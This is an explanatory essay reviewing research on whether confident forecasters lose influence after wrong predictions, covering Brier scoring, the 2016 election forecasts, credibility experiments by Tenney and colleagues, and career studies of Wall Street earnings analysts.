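# Do confident public forecasters lose influence after being wrong?

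## What counts as confident, wrong and influential

Many people build a living or a reputation partly on public predictions. Economists predict recessions, columnists predict elections, epidemiologists predict how far an outbreak will spread, and executives predict what a technology will do by a given year. Some speak with great certainty and turn out to be wrong. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each studied parts of the question of whether these forecasters then lose influence. The answer matters to anyone deciding how strongly to put a view, including people who warn about artificial intelligence and people who think the warnings are overblown.

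Common sense supports both answers. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, compare the forecaster to a car mechanic. A mechanic who confidently names a fault gets paid even if the diagnosis is wrong, while one who admits to being unsure loses the customer to someone less scrupulous. But they also think a bold forecast can hurt a forecaster's reputation more if it is wrong than it would help if it were right. One of them built a model of presidential elections in 1992 but didn't do so again for later elections, partly because one unlucky result "could make us look like fools". Finding out which pressure is stronger requires data, and the results depend heavily on what counts as confidence, error and influence.

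### Confident forecasts and falsifiable ones

A confident forecast is a prediction stated as certain or nearly certain, whether in words, numbers or manner. Numerical forecasts are easy to classify with a threshold, and 95% is a reasonable one because *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for US intelligence analysts, defines "almost certain" and "nearly certain" as a probability of 95 to 99%. Verbal forecasts are harder to classify because people can interpret the same phrase very differently. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants in a forecasting workshop gave the phrase "fair chance" probabilities ranging from 15% to 75%.

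A forecast is falsifiable if it is specific enough for events to show it to be wrong, which usually means it includes a date. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The statement that all swans are white is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, whereas no observation could refute the statement that white swans exist.

How confident a forecast sounds is separate from how easy it is to check. "The dollar is finished" sounds very confident, but it can't be proved wrong because it gives no date and doesn't define "finished". "There is a 55% chance of an election by June" is easy to check but expresses little confidence. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that high-status pundits have learned to appear to make bold predictions without risking being proved wrong. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions,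 the time frame and the likelihood, so they can plausibly deny later that they made the claim that failed.

In *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, Metaxas and Leigh (2013) counted the falsifiable forecasts on two Australian Sunday political programmes, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*, in the three months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections. They found 20 in about 32 hours of television, or one every 96 minutes. The 15 on *Insiders* took up about 45 seconds in total. They chose Sunday talk shows because the format produces more predictions than other political news, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower.

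They judged 13 of the 20 correct. The figure of 65% deserves little weight. Six of the fifteen *Insiders* forecasts were guesses about when the prime minister would call the election or hold it. All five of the forecasts that Metaxas and Leigh rated easy came true, against eight of the other fifteen. Two party strategists made four forecasts between them, each one favourable to their own side, and got one right. Some of the grading was also a matter of opinion. The pair marked two forecasts about public support for a mining tax as correct because support was strong when they wrote, and Leigh was by then a member of parliament for Labor, the party that had brought in the tax. (The transcripts are public, so anyone who doubts a grade can redo it.)

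For the rest of the airtime, the pundits relied on phrases like "maybe", "could be", "my guess" and "wait and see". One panellist, asked about surprising seats in 2010, named the seat of Canning, praised Labor's candidate there and finished with "Watch Canning." The candidate lost, but there was a swing towards her while Labor lost ground across the state. Metaxas and Leigh could not decide whether the panellist had been right, and the prediction was probably too vague for anyone to judge.

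So most of what pundits say on programmes like these can't be shown to be clearly wrong. A commentator who has kept an audience for twenty years may have done so despite many mistakes, or may have made very few that viewers could identify.

### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts that do come with a number are hard to judge for a different reason. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Taken literally, only forecasts of 0% and 100% can be refuted by a single event. Anything in between has to be judged over many forecasts.

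One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A poorly calibrated forecaster can be too confident or too cautious. Gelman and colleagues report that events given an 80% chance by the election site FiveThirtyEight happened about 88% of the time, which suggests its forecasts were too cautious. They add that this record comes from only a few election years.

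The other common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Two hypothetical forecasters assess the same ten events. One gives every event a 95% chance of happening, and the other gives every event a 70% chance. Seven of the ten happen.

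| | Gives 95% | Gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an event that happens | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Score on an event that does not happen | 0.9025 | 0.49 |
| Average over all ten | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

The 95% forecaster scores better than the cautious one on each of the seven hits but worse overall, because the penalties for the three misses are so large. Even someone who answered 50% every time would have scored better. But confidence doesn't always worsen the score. If nine of the events had happened, the 95% forecaster would have done better, averaging 0.0925 against the cautious forecaster's 0.13.

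If an audience sees only one of the ten events, and it is a miss, both forecasters look bad. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a 70% chance will miss three times in ten, so one miss is almost no evidence against the 70% forecaster. It is stronger evidence against the 95% forecaster, who should miss only once in twenty, though this could be that one miss. The audience would need to see all ten events to conclude much. If the 95% forecasts were well calibrated and the events independent, three or more misses in ten would happen only about 1% of the time.

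Even ten events give only a rough test of calibration. Gelman and colleagues calculate that for ten independent events forecast at 70%, the share that happens has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. If anywhere from five to nine of the events happen, the result is consistent with good calibration. Ten American presidential elections take about forty years.

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, includes an example with nearly the same numbers as the table above. In it, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Brier's version of the score adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and gave a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.42, which is twice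 0.21. The 70% forecaster in the table above may likewise know nothing except the average. The actual forecasts in Brier's table, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Being calibrated is therefore a fairly modest achievement, and an audience might sensibly want more from an expert.

Brier also warned that a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero or one, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". That was reasonable for a weather bureau that scored its forecasts. Much of the dispute about public forecasters is over whether such a forecaster fools talk show viewers, who don't keep score.

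The 2016 US presidential election is a real example of the two forecasters. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who ran a forecasting site called the Princeton Election Consortium, gave Hillary Clinton a 95% chance of winning in early October. He wrote in a post at the time, *Some secrets are not dirty* (Wang, 2016), that predicting presidential elections from polls "is not very hard". By election day, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016), Wang's figure was over 99%, while Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight had Clinton in the low 70s. Donald Trump won. On that one event, Wang's Brier score was about 0.98 and Silver's about 0.5. If Clinton had won, Wang would have had the better score, and the public would have learned almost nothing about which of them understood the uncertainty.

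### Measures of influence

Influence is the weight others give a person's views. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use stand-ins: how far people move towards someone's advice in an experiment, how highly they rate the person's competence or status, whether the person keeps a job, how many followers they have, how often the media contact them, and whether they win or keep public office.

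Different people give these rewards for different reasons. An employer with records of past forecasts may care about accuracy. A television producer wants a guest who will hold an audience, and followers may want someone who argues for their side. A forecaster can therefore lose colleagues' respect and gain viewers because of the same mistake.

Several of these measures moved separately in Wang's career. Schulson's *Meet a Polling Analyst Who Got the 2016 Election Totally Wrong* credits him with predicting the 2012 elections better than almost anyone. Warner and Bystrom's *Understanding the Unprecedented 2016 Campaign* recounts that the day before the 2016 vote, *Wired* declared that Wang had replaced Silver as the true hero of election data, and attributes this to the bold certainty of his forecast. Wang had promised to eat a bug if Trump won more than 240 electoral votes, and The Daily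 Princetonian's *U. professor eats bug on live television* (2016) describes him doing so on CNN after the election. This adds to a count of his media appearances but is very weak evidence of how much anyone trusted his next forecast.

Gelman and colleagues note, with some irritation, that the *New York Times* had Wang explaining the polls after the election he had got so wrong. He advised New Jersey's redistricting commission in 2021, and Harvard's Ash Center, in its profile *Sam Wang*, lists him as a policy fellow for 2025–26. In June 2026 he ran for Congress in a New Jersey Democratic primary and lost with between 8% and 10% of the vote, as Fox (2026) reports in *Adam Hamawy wins wide-open NJ-12 race in major victory for the left*. His academic posts suggest that his standing held up well, and his defeat is weak evidence of lost influence because most people who run for Congress lose.

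The audience also has to agree that the forecast was wrong. The cartoonist Scott Adams wrote shortly before the 2016 election that Trump had a 98% chance of winning in a landslide. Trump won with a minority of the votes cast, so Gelman and colleagues count the forecast as a failure. Adams claimed victory, and reported that his Twitter following had reached 100,000. His followers apparently judged him on the winner and ignored the margin. Researchers would draw opposite lessons from his gain in followers depending on whether they recorded his forecast as wrong or right.

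### Two obstacles to an answer

Fox explains Wang's primary loss without mentioning his 2016 miss. The winner had Bernie Sanders's support and close to $1.6 million of advertising from an allied group, and Wang had little support beyond the Princeton area. Perhaps some voters held the crickets against him, though others may have known his name only because of them. Nobody can tell what effect the error had, because nobody can observe how Wang would have done without it. Tetlock makes the general point by citing the economic historian Robert Fogel, who held that any causal claim about the past rests on an assumption about what would have happened if the cause had been different.

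People often confuse two comparisons. The first is between a confident forecaster who was wrong and an equally confident one who was right, and it measures how much influence the error took away. The second is between a confident forecaster who was wrong and a more cautious one who forecast the same event. This is the comparison that matters to someone choosing how strongly to speak. The two can give different answers. Wang may well have lost standing when Clinton lost and still have ended up better known than if he had given her a 70% chance throughout October, because his certainty was what drew *Wired* to him. In experiments, researchers can make both comparisons by assigning confidence and error at random. When they study real careers, they have to look for similar people whose forecasts turned out differently, or follow the same people before and after a miss.

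The other obstacle is a selection effect: we see only some of the cases. Lists of famous failed predictions include only people who are still famous. If a hundred commentators make the same confident mistake and ninety lose their columns, someone who later collects examples from the commentators still on air will find the remaining ten and conclude that being wrong has no consequences. Gelman and colleagues write that the media environment "tolerates failure from some, not all", and they suggest that worries about reputation drive some forecasters out of the business. The 1992 modeller who stopped after one election is an example, and would not appear on any list of failures.

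The solution is to list forecasters before anyone knows how their forecasts will turn out, and then follow all of them, including those who drop out of public view. Metaxas and Leigh had the beginnings of such a list, with 24 named pundits and the number of times each appeared. But they had only 20 forecasts, fewer than one per pundit, which is too few to rank anyone, and they did not examine what happened to the pundits whose forecasts failed.

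## Laboratory tests of confident advisers who turn out wrong

Psychologists can test how an error affects an adviser's credibility by inventing advisers, deciding which of them turn out to be wrong, and asking participants how much they trust each one. For some years the results seemed contradictory. Mock jurors turned against confident witnesses who made a mistake, but members of small groups kept giving high status to confident people even after learning that those people weren't as good at the task as they had seemed.

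### Witnesses and group members

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) reported two witness experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the doubtful witness more credible when there was one. A doubtful prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

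This design includes confident witnesses who were right and cautious ones who were wrong, so it allows both of the comparisons that people tend to confuse. But only about a dozen students can have read each version. The other experiment had 103 participants and two witnesses, one confident and one not, who disagreed about a car accident. Participants first believed the confident witness, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Those errors had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were apparently judging the witnesses themselves.

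The researchers think the conclusion was about calibration. A witness who is sure and wrong has shown that their certainty is unreliable, while a doubtful witness who makes the same mistake has shown some awareness of their own limits. This reasoning is sensible, as is holding one miss more against a forecaster who said 95% than against one who said 70%.

People also seem to care whether the witness had good reason to be sure. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney published two more car accident experiments in 2008 and concluded that credibility depends on whether sources "were justified in believing what they believed". *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports a replication and an extension. It gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. In the experiments, strong evidence like this restored trust in a speaker who had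 been confident and wrong. Trust also fell in speakers who had been confident and right but turned out to have only weak evidence. A public forecaster may therefore keep some credibility by pointing to the evidence available at the time. This might not have helped Wang, since Silver was also working from polls and was much less sure.

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) summarises three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), which measured how much status people gave to members of their group. Kennedy and colleagues either observed overconfidence as it arose in group work or created it by having people act confident through posture and tone of voice. The others gave confident people higher status at first, then saw clear, objective information about how everyone had performed. The overconfident may have lost some status at that point, but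 they still ranked no lower than people who had judged their own ability accurately.

One group of researchers had measured credibility and the other status, which alone might have explained their conflicting results. Tenney joined Anderson and Moore to test another explanation, the way people expressed confidence. Her witnesses had stated it in words, while the people in the status studies had mostly shown it by their manner.

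### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

In their first experiment, Tenney and colleagues recruited 444 people online and had them guess the emotion in each of ten photographs of faces as a practice round. Participants then had to choose a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would decide their chances of winning $50. The two candidates, both men, had supposedly done the same practice round.

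Half the participants read what the candidates thought of their own performance. The confident one claimed to have done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. The other half instead watched 30-second videos in which the candidates talked about things like where they came from and how many siblings they had. The confident man spread his arms over the backs of the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly. The cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they wanted to work with each candidate and how much they trusted him to do well. They then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and rated them again.

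In both versions, about two-thirds of participants chose the confident man at first. After participants learned the scores, 60% of those who had read statements chose the cautious man, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. The gaps in the ratings were small, about 0.3 standard deviations in each direction.

The pattern appeared again with 201 people guessing ages instead of emotions, and with 311 people judging two women, although the confident woman's remaining lead in the videos was only marginally significant. In the second experiment, 256 students either read statements or met each candidate in person for a minute, and this time learned that both had scored about average. Afterwards, 63% of those who had read statements preferred the cautious man, while 65% of those who had met the candidates preferred the confident one.

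| Average rating (1 to 6) | Confident, before | Confident, after | Cautious, before | Cautious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, words | 4.39 | 2.80 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Men, manner on video | 4.12 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 2.45 |
| Women, words | 4.63 | 2.89 | 3.39 | 3.31 |
| Women, manner on video | 4.51 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 2.64 |
| Men, words (students) | 4.39 | 3.50 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| Men, manner in person (students) | 4.74 | 4.33 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

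The averages suggest that the choice between words and manner often made more difference to the cautious candidate's rating than to the confident one's. This differs a little from the usual summary, that people punish overconfidence in words and forgive it in manner. In the first experiment, the confident man lost well over a point in both versions and ended up with almost the same rating, 2.80 in one and 2.82 in the other. His cautious rival kept his rating after the poor score if he had predicted it, but lost 0.62 points if he had only looked timid. The cautious candidate accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between words and manner among the men on video, and for even more of it among the women. It was only with the students that the confident man himself clearly fell further when he had used words.

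This matters for applying the results to forecasters. In the online experiments, the cautious candidate had made a correct prediction about himself and got credit for it. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance and then sees it fail to happen can't claim the same credit, because to most people that looks like a miss too. So the experiments may exaggerate how much better off a cautious forecaster would be after the same disappointment. (The student experiment is an odd case, because the man who had expected to score below average was also wrong. His rating went up anyway, so participants don't seem to have minded an error in that direction.)

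### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference between words and manner to plausible deniability. If someone says "I'm certain", listeners can remember the sentence, repeat it to others and compare it with what happened. A loud voice is much more ambiguous. The speaker might be 60% sure or 95% sure, or might be loud for reasons unrelated to the question. If she turns out to be wrong, an admirer can reasonably object that she never said she was sure.

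A rival explanation is that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive it even when it was clearly unjustified. The last three experiments test the two explanations against each other.

The third experiment, with 462 people online, repeated the first but added a denial. After the bad scores, both candidates said they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated the believability of the confident man's denial at 3.63 out of 6 if he had only acted confident, but at 2.33 if he had stated his confidence in words. The difference is large, at more than a full standard deviation, but not very surprising, because participants in the version with words had read a statement from him that contradicted the denial. The experiment confirms that a confident manner is easier to disown than confident words, but it doesn't show that this is why people stay loyal to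 a confident person.

The fourth is a better test because all the participants watched the same videos. In them, a man tapped answers into an iPad for about 20 seconds, either nodding and moving fluidly or hesitating and shaking his head. The researchers told some participants that he was doing the emotion test and the others that he was rating products online. Any difference between the two groups' ratings therefore had to come from what they believed he was doing.

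In both groups, most people initially wanted the confident man. After seeing the poor test scores, 63% of those who thought he had been rating products still chose him, compared with 47% of those who thought they had seen him confidently taking the test. This counts against the idea that people will forgive a confident manner whatever it refers to, but it is weaker evidence that they punish it. The cautious man's small lead in the ratings, 3.00 to 2.84, was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which left out 34 people who had misjudged which candidate was more confident. With them included, it just reached significance.

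The fourth experiment has another difficulty. A man who confidently rates products has not been overconfident about an emotion test, so it's debatable whether he has anything to deny. The fifth experiment deals with this by having two advisers recommend business decisions in videos a few seconds long. The 302 participants, all students, played managers. One adviser sounded sure about both decisions, and the other sounded sure about one and hesitant about the other. Some participants also read statements of how confident each adviser was, some only watched the videos, and some watched them with the sound off. Everyone then learned that each adviser had made one very good decision and one disastrous one.

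Participants who had read the statements now rated the confident adviser as worse at the job than the cautious one, at 3.14 to 3.49. Those who had heard the videos without reading statements leaned the same way, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Those who had watched without sound rated the two about equally. When asked whom they would believe about a further decision, 68% of those who had read the statements and 62% of those who had heard the videos chose the cautious adviser, compared with 43% of those who had watched without sound. This last group had still thought the confident adviser was surer of his decisions than the cautious one, so they had some reason to judge him overconfident.

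But participants who watched the silent videos had also thought the adviser less sure than the other participants did. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference between the silent videos and the videos with written statements was no longer significant, though the difference between the silent videos and the videos with sound was. They argue that an adviser's apparent certainty about a specific decision is part of what deniability means, so the adjustment removes some of the effect they were looking for. That's reasonable, but there may be a simpler explanation: the adviser in the silent videos seemed less overconfident, so participants had less reason to blame him. The fifth experiment was also the only one the researchers didn't preregister, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis plan beforehand.

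The experiments are good evidence that people hold confidence against someone mainly when they can connect it to a claim that turned out to be false. Whether the person expressed that confidence in words or through manner seems to matter less in itself. Tenney and colleagues point out that speakers can also deny what their words implied, as a driver could after asking a police officer whether there is "some way we can take care of the ticket here". A pundit who announces that the dollar is finished could probably do the same. But this is an extrapolation, because none of the five experiments tested a vague verbal prediction.

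Vagueness doesn't always protect a forecaster. *Cultivating Credibility with Probability Words and Numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasts in words, like "unlikely", with forecasts in numbers. When a forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened anyway, people found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number. When the event didn't happen, they found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been in words. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel think that "unlikely" sounds like advice to ignore the possibility, while a low number leaves it open. A forecaster who avoids numbers to have an excuse later may therefore seem less credible after a surprise, at least if listeners take the words as a recommendation.

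### How much people follow advice after errors

Ratings of trust don't necessarily tell us whether people act on what an adviser says. A more direct method is to ask people for a forecast, show them the adviser's forecast, and see how far they move:

share of the gap closed = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

A score of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

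*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) used this measure with 107 business students in Turkey who were forecasting stock prices. One group first saw an adviser's forecasts for twelve stocks alongside the actual prices, and these forecasts were off by an average of about 3%. Another group saw forecasts that were off by about 15%, and a third saw no track record. The adviser also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the price 90% of the time. The accurate adviser's ranges did so for ten of the twelve stocks and the inaccurate adviser's for only two, so the second group could see that its adviser was overconfident.

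All three groups then received identical advice on twelve new stocks. Students who had seen the accurate record closed 42% of the gap on average, while those who had seen the terrible record and those who had seen no record both closed 18%. Compared with seeing no record, seeing the accurate one increased the adviser's influence, but seeing the terrible one does not seem to have reduced it.

This experiment doesn't show that bad records are harmless. With only about 35 students in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate penalty. The result also depends on the measure used, because the three groups didn't differ significantly on a version of the score that counts movement away from the advice as well as towards it. The unknown adviser is also a low standard for comparison, since the students barely trusted that one either. Falling to that level would be a serious loss for a famous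 forecaster.

A second experiment, with 93 students, tested status instead of accuracy. Önkal and colleagues attributed the same advice to a well-known financial analyst, a taxi driver or an unnamed source. The students closed 47% of the gap for the analyst, 24% for the taxi driver and 40% for the unnamed source. The analyst's lead over the unnamed source was not statistically significant, so most of the effect may have come from the students discounting the taxi driver. When two later experiments combined status with track record, a good record tended to outweigh status for non-experts, while professionals took both into account. These results are fairly encouraging about people's ability to learn from a record, but the researchers showed participants the record and a final summary of the adviser's overall performance, which viewers of a Sunday talk show don't get.

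Audiences also have to decide how to weigh old errors against new ones. McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, studied this with thousands of Americans, whom they paid according to the accuracy of their inflation forecasts. Participants saw three years of a central bank's quarterly forecasts next to the actual inflation rates. They forecast the next quarter, saw the bank's own forecast, and could then revise theirs. McMahon and Rholes measured credibility by the share of the gap that participants closed, as in the stock price experiments, and compared it with a theoretical ideal:

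ideal share = β / (α + β)

Here α is the precision of the participant's own forecast and β is the precision of the bank's. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. If the bank's typical error is half the size of the participant's, then β is four times α, and the participant should move 80% of the way towards the bank's forecast.

Participants gave more weight to banks with better records, but by the formula's standard they still trusted inaccurate banks too much and accurate ones too little. McMahon and Rholes then varied the timing of the large errors while keeping the average error the same. They argue that an ideal forecaster would trust the banks equally with such a short record. Participants instead relied mainly on recent performance, and did so more strongly when it was bad than when it was good, so a bank could lose credibility much faster than it could rebuild it.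 The same pattern appeared when participants forecast long-run inflation, and regardless of whether the bank's forecasts had been too high or too low.

The bank regained some credibility when it backed up its new forecast with a text, and more when the text added that it had done better than other forecasters. The gain disappeared if the text admitted that the bank had done worse than others. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its past errors on unforeseeable shocks or on its own policy mistakes. McMahon and Rholes also found some support outside the laboratory, where UK bond markets reacted more strongly to Bank of England communications when the Bank's recent forecasts had been accurate.

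McMahon and Rholes studied accuracy and did not compare a bank that sounded certain with one that sounded unsure, so their results don't show whether sounding certain makes a recent error more damaging. The results do suggest that an audience will give more weight to a forecaster's latest miss than to an equally large one from three years ago, if it sees both.

### Strangers and loyal audiences

Almost all of these participants were judging someone they had never heard of, or an institution that didn't exist. They had no reason to defend the adviser and no political stake in the answer. Someone who has followed a commentator for ten years may have both, and may also remember many correct predictions. One miss should change that person's mind less than it changes the mind of a participant with nothing else to go on. The participants also had to take the researcher's word that the adviser had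 failed. Tenney and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, a person can create deniability after the fact by attacking whoever reports the error, for example by calling the report "fake news". Scott Adams claimed victory after forecasting a Trump landslide, without needing to attack anyone who reported the error.

Most participants were also paying attention, which appears to matter a great deal. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, compared how adults and children aged five and six judge whom to believe. In one experiment, as described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was unsure about the statement that turned out to be false. Adults who could concentrate later believed the witness who had been unsure. Children, and adults who had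 to do another mental task at the same time, believed the one who was always confident. People who half-watch a panel discussion while cooking may well be more like the distracted adults.

Participants also usually had to compare a confident person with a cautious one who had an equal score, a choice that audiences rarely face. A television producer who prefers confident guests may never put the cautious one on air. The early advantage of confidence, which appeared in every one of Tenney and colleagues' experiments, could then determine who gets an audience at all.

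Familiarity might sometimes work against a confident person. Tenney and colleagues suggest that friends and coworkers know someone's normal behavior well enough to tell real certainty about a particular claim from a habitually loud voice. Regular viewers may learn to do the same with a pundit who is emphatic about everything. The experiments can't show whether they do, because the participants who judged manner saw each person for a minute at most.

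## Wall Street analysts and professional economic forecasters

A brokerage can judge its stock analysts on far more results than the handful that a participant in a laboratory experiment usually has for judging an adviser. The typical analyst follows about nine companies, forecasts each one's annual earnings per share, and learns within a year how far off the forecast was. Commercial databases keep these forecasts with the analyst's identity and employer, and they include analysts who later left the business, so researchers can start with everyone who made forecasts instead of with the people who are still famous.

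An analyst who forecasts earnings of $2.10 a share doesn't say how likely that figure is, so researchers can't sort the recorded forecasts into confident and cautious ones. Economists instead look at boldness, which is how far a forecast is from the average of other forecasts. Boldness suggests confidence, because a bold forecaster is backing their own judgement against everyone else's, but it is not the same as claiming to be 95% sure.

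### Careers as a measure of reward

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they used moves between brokerages to measure reward. Big investment banks like Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch pay much better than small regional or specialist firms, and a few analysts earn more than $15 million a year. Each year, they classified ten brokerages as high-status, choosing those with the most analysts on the "All-American" list, which the magazine *Institutional Investor* compiles from money managers' votes. These ten employed about 23% of all analysts. Hong and Kubik counted a job change into this group as a move up and one out of it as a move down.

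Comparing raw errors would have been unfair, because some companies are harder to predict than others. Hong and Kubik instead ranked all the analysts who covered a company by the size of their errors and converted the ranks into scores:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

If eight analysts cover a company, the most accurate scores 100, the third most accurate scores about 71, and the least accurate scores 0. Each analyst's overall score was the average across all the companies they covered over three years. Hong and Kubik then estimated how a very high or very low score changed the chance of a move in the following year, adjusting for things like experience, employer and the number of companies covered. They did the same for optimism, measured by how often an analyst's forecasts were above the other analysts' average.

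| Analyst's record over three years | Change in yearly chance of moving down (average 7.8%) | Change in yearly chance of moving up (average 2.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate 10% | −2.5 points (not significant) | +1.1 points |
| Most optimistic 10%, accuracy held fixed | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Least optimistic 10%, accuracy held fixed | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.3 points (not significant) |

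Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely to move down, and extremely accurate ones about 41% more likely to move up. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 52%, but in the detailed results 52% is how much extreme inaccuracy reduced the chance of moving up.) Errors hurt analysts' careers, though usually not quickly. In any one year, roughly seven in eight of the least accurate analysts at top brokerages did not move down, although some may have left the profession, which this measure doesn't count. The penalty at these brokerages fell mainly on the least accurate tenth and differed little among analysts in the middle of the ranking.

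The results disappeared when Hong and Kubik used the absolute size of the errors instead of the ranking. This may mean that employers forgive an analyst for being wrong when everyone else was wrong too. If every analyst who covers an airline fails to foresee a jump in fuel prices, none of them falls in the ranking. But absolute error is a poor measure of skill because it partly reflects which companies an analyst covers, so the result is only weak evidence that employers forgive shared mistakes.

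Optimism appears to have helped analysts move up more than accuracy did. With accuracy held fixed, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. The 90% figure only just reaches statistical significance, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, brokerages have a financial reason to reward optimism, because optimistic forecasts help sell shares, which brings in trading commissions, and please the companies whose business the bankers want. Hong and Kubik recall that Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen, who was sceptical of technology companies' projections, with Henry Blodget, who was happy to go along with them. After the dot-com stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him the coveted assignment of covering Microsoft.

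All of this evidence is observational. Hong and Kubik think employers may not have looked at earnings forecasts at all. Accurate forecasters probably had a better general understanding of the companies they covered, and their employers may have noticed that instead.

### When accuracy counted for less

Inaccuracy did less damage to the careers of analysts who covered companies their employer had underwritten. An investment bank that underwrites a company's first public sale of shares finds buyers and collects a fee. The bank wants a high price, and a gloomy forecast from its own analyst doesn't help. Among analysts at top brokerages who covered no companies underwritten by their employer, being in the bottom tenth for accuracy raised the yearly chance of moving down by about six percentage points. The increase was about two points smaller for analysts whose employer had underwritten 5% of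 the companies they covered. Optimism also gave these analysts more protection against moving down. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

Inaccuracy also hurt analysts' careers less during the stock market boom. It raised their chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points between 1986 and 1995, but by 4.6 points between 1996 and 2000. Hong and Kubik think promoting stocks had become a bigger part of the job and brokerages had become somewhat less disciplined about objective research. The reward for optimism also seemed to grow, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

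Fame also helped protect inaccurate analysts. Extreme inaccuracy raised the chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points for ordinary analysts but only 1.6 points for those who had been All-Americans the year before. These stars brought their employers publicity and clients, so accuracy may have been a smaller part of their value. But even an employer who cared only about accuracy might have been lenient with them, because money managers tend to vote for analysts they think are good at forecasting, and three bad years are weaker evidence against someone with a strong earlier reputation.

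Some clients may prefer consistent errors to smaller ones. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts whose errors were consistent were less likely to be demoted and more likely to become All-Stars. If an analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low, a client can add five cents and get a perfect forecast. The client can't do this with an analyst who is three cents too high one year and three cents too low the next, even though the errors are smaller. They also found that consistency mattered more, and the accuracy of the stated forecast mattered less, where institutional investors were more heavily involved, presumably because professionals are better at making the correction.

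### Young analysts and bold forecasts

Inexperienced analysts have less of a reputation to protect them when they are wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokerages were more likely to fire inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts. This second result is closer to the choice forecasters face, because it compares analysts who were equally accurate but differed in how far they strayed from the consensus. Young analysts seem to have responded to the risk. In an earlier draft, Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998) reported that older analysts tended to publish their forecasts sooner and deviate more from the consensus.

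"Terminated" may be too strong a word, because the researchers could see only that analysts had disappeared from the data. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017), in *Navigating Wall Street*, used sites like LinkedIn to find where departing analysts went. About 32% went straight to investment firms that buy stocks, and these analysts had been no less accurate than those who stayed. The best forecasters among them tended to go to places like hedge funds, which many analysts would consider a promotion. If some of the young analysts who left had better offers, the data may understate the penalty for inaccuracy. The data may also overstate the penalty for boldness, because a hedge fund might well want someone who disagrees with the crowd.

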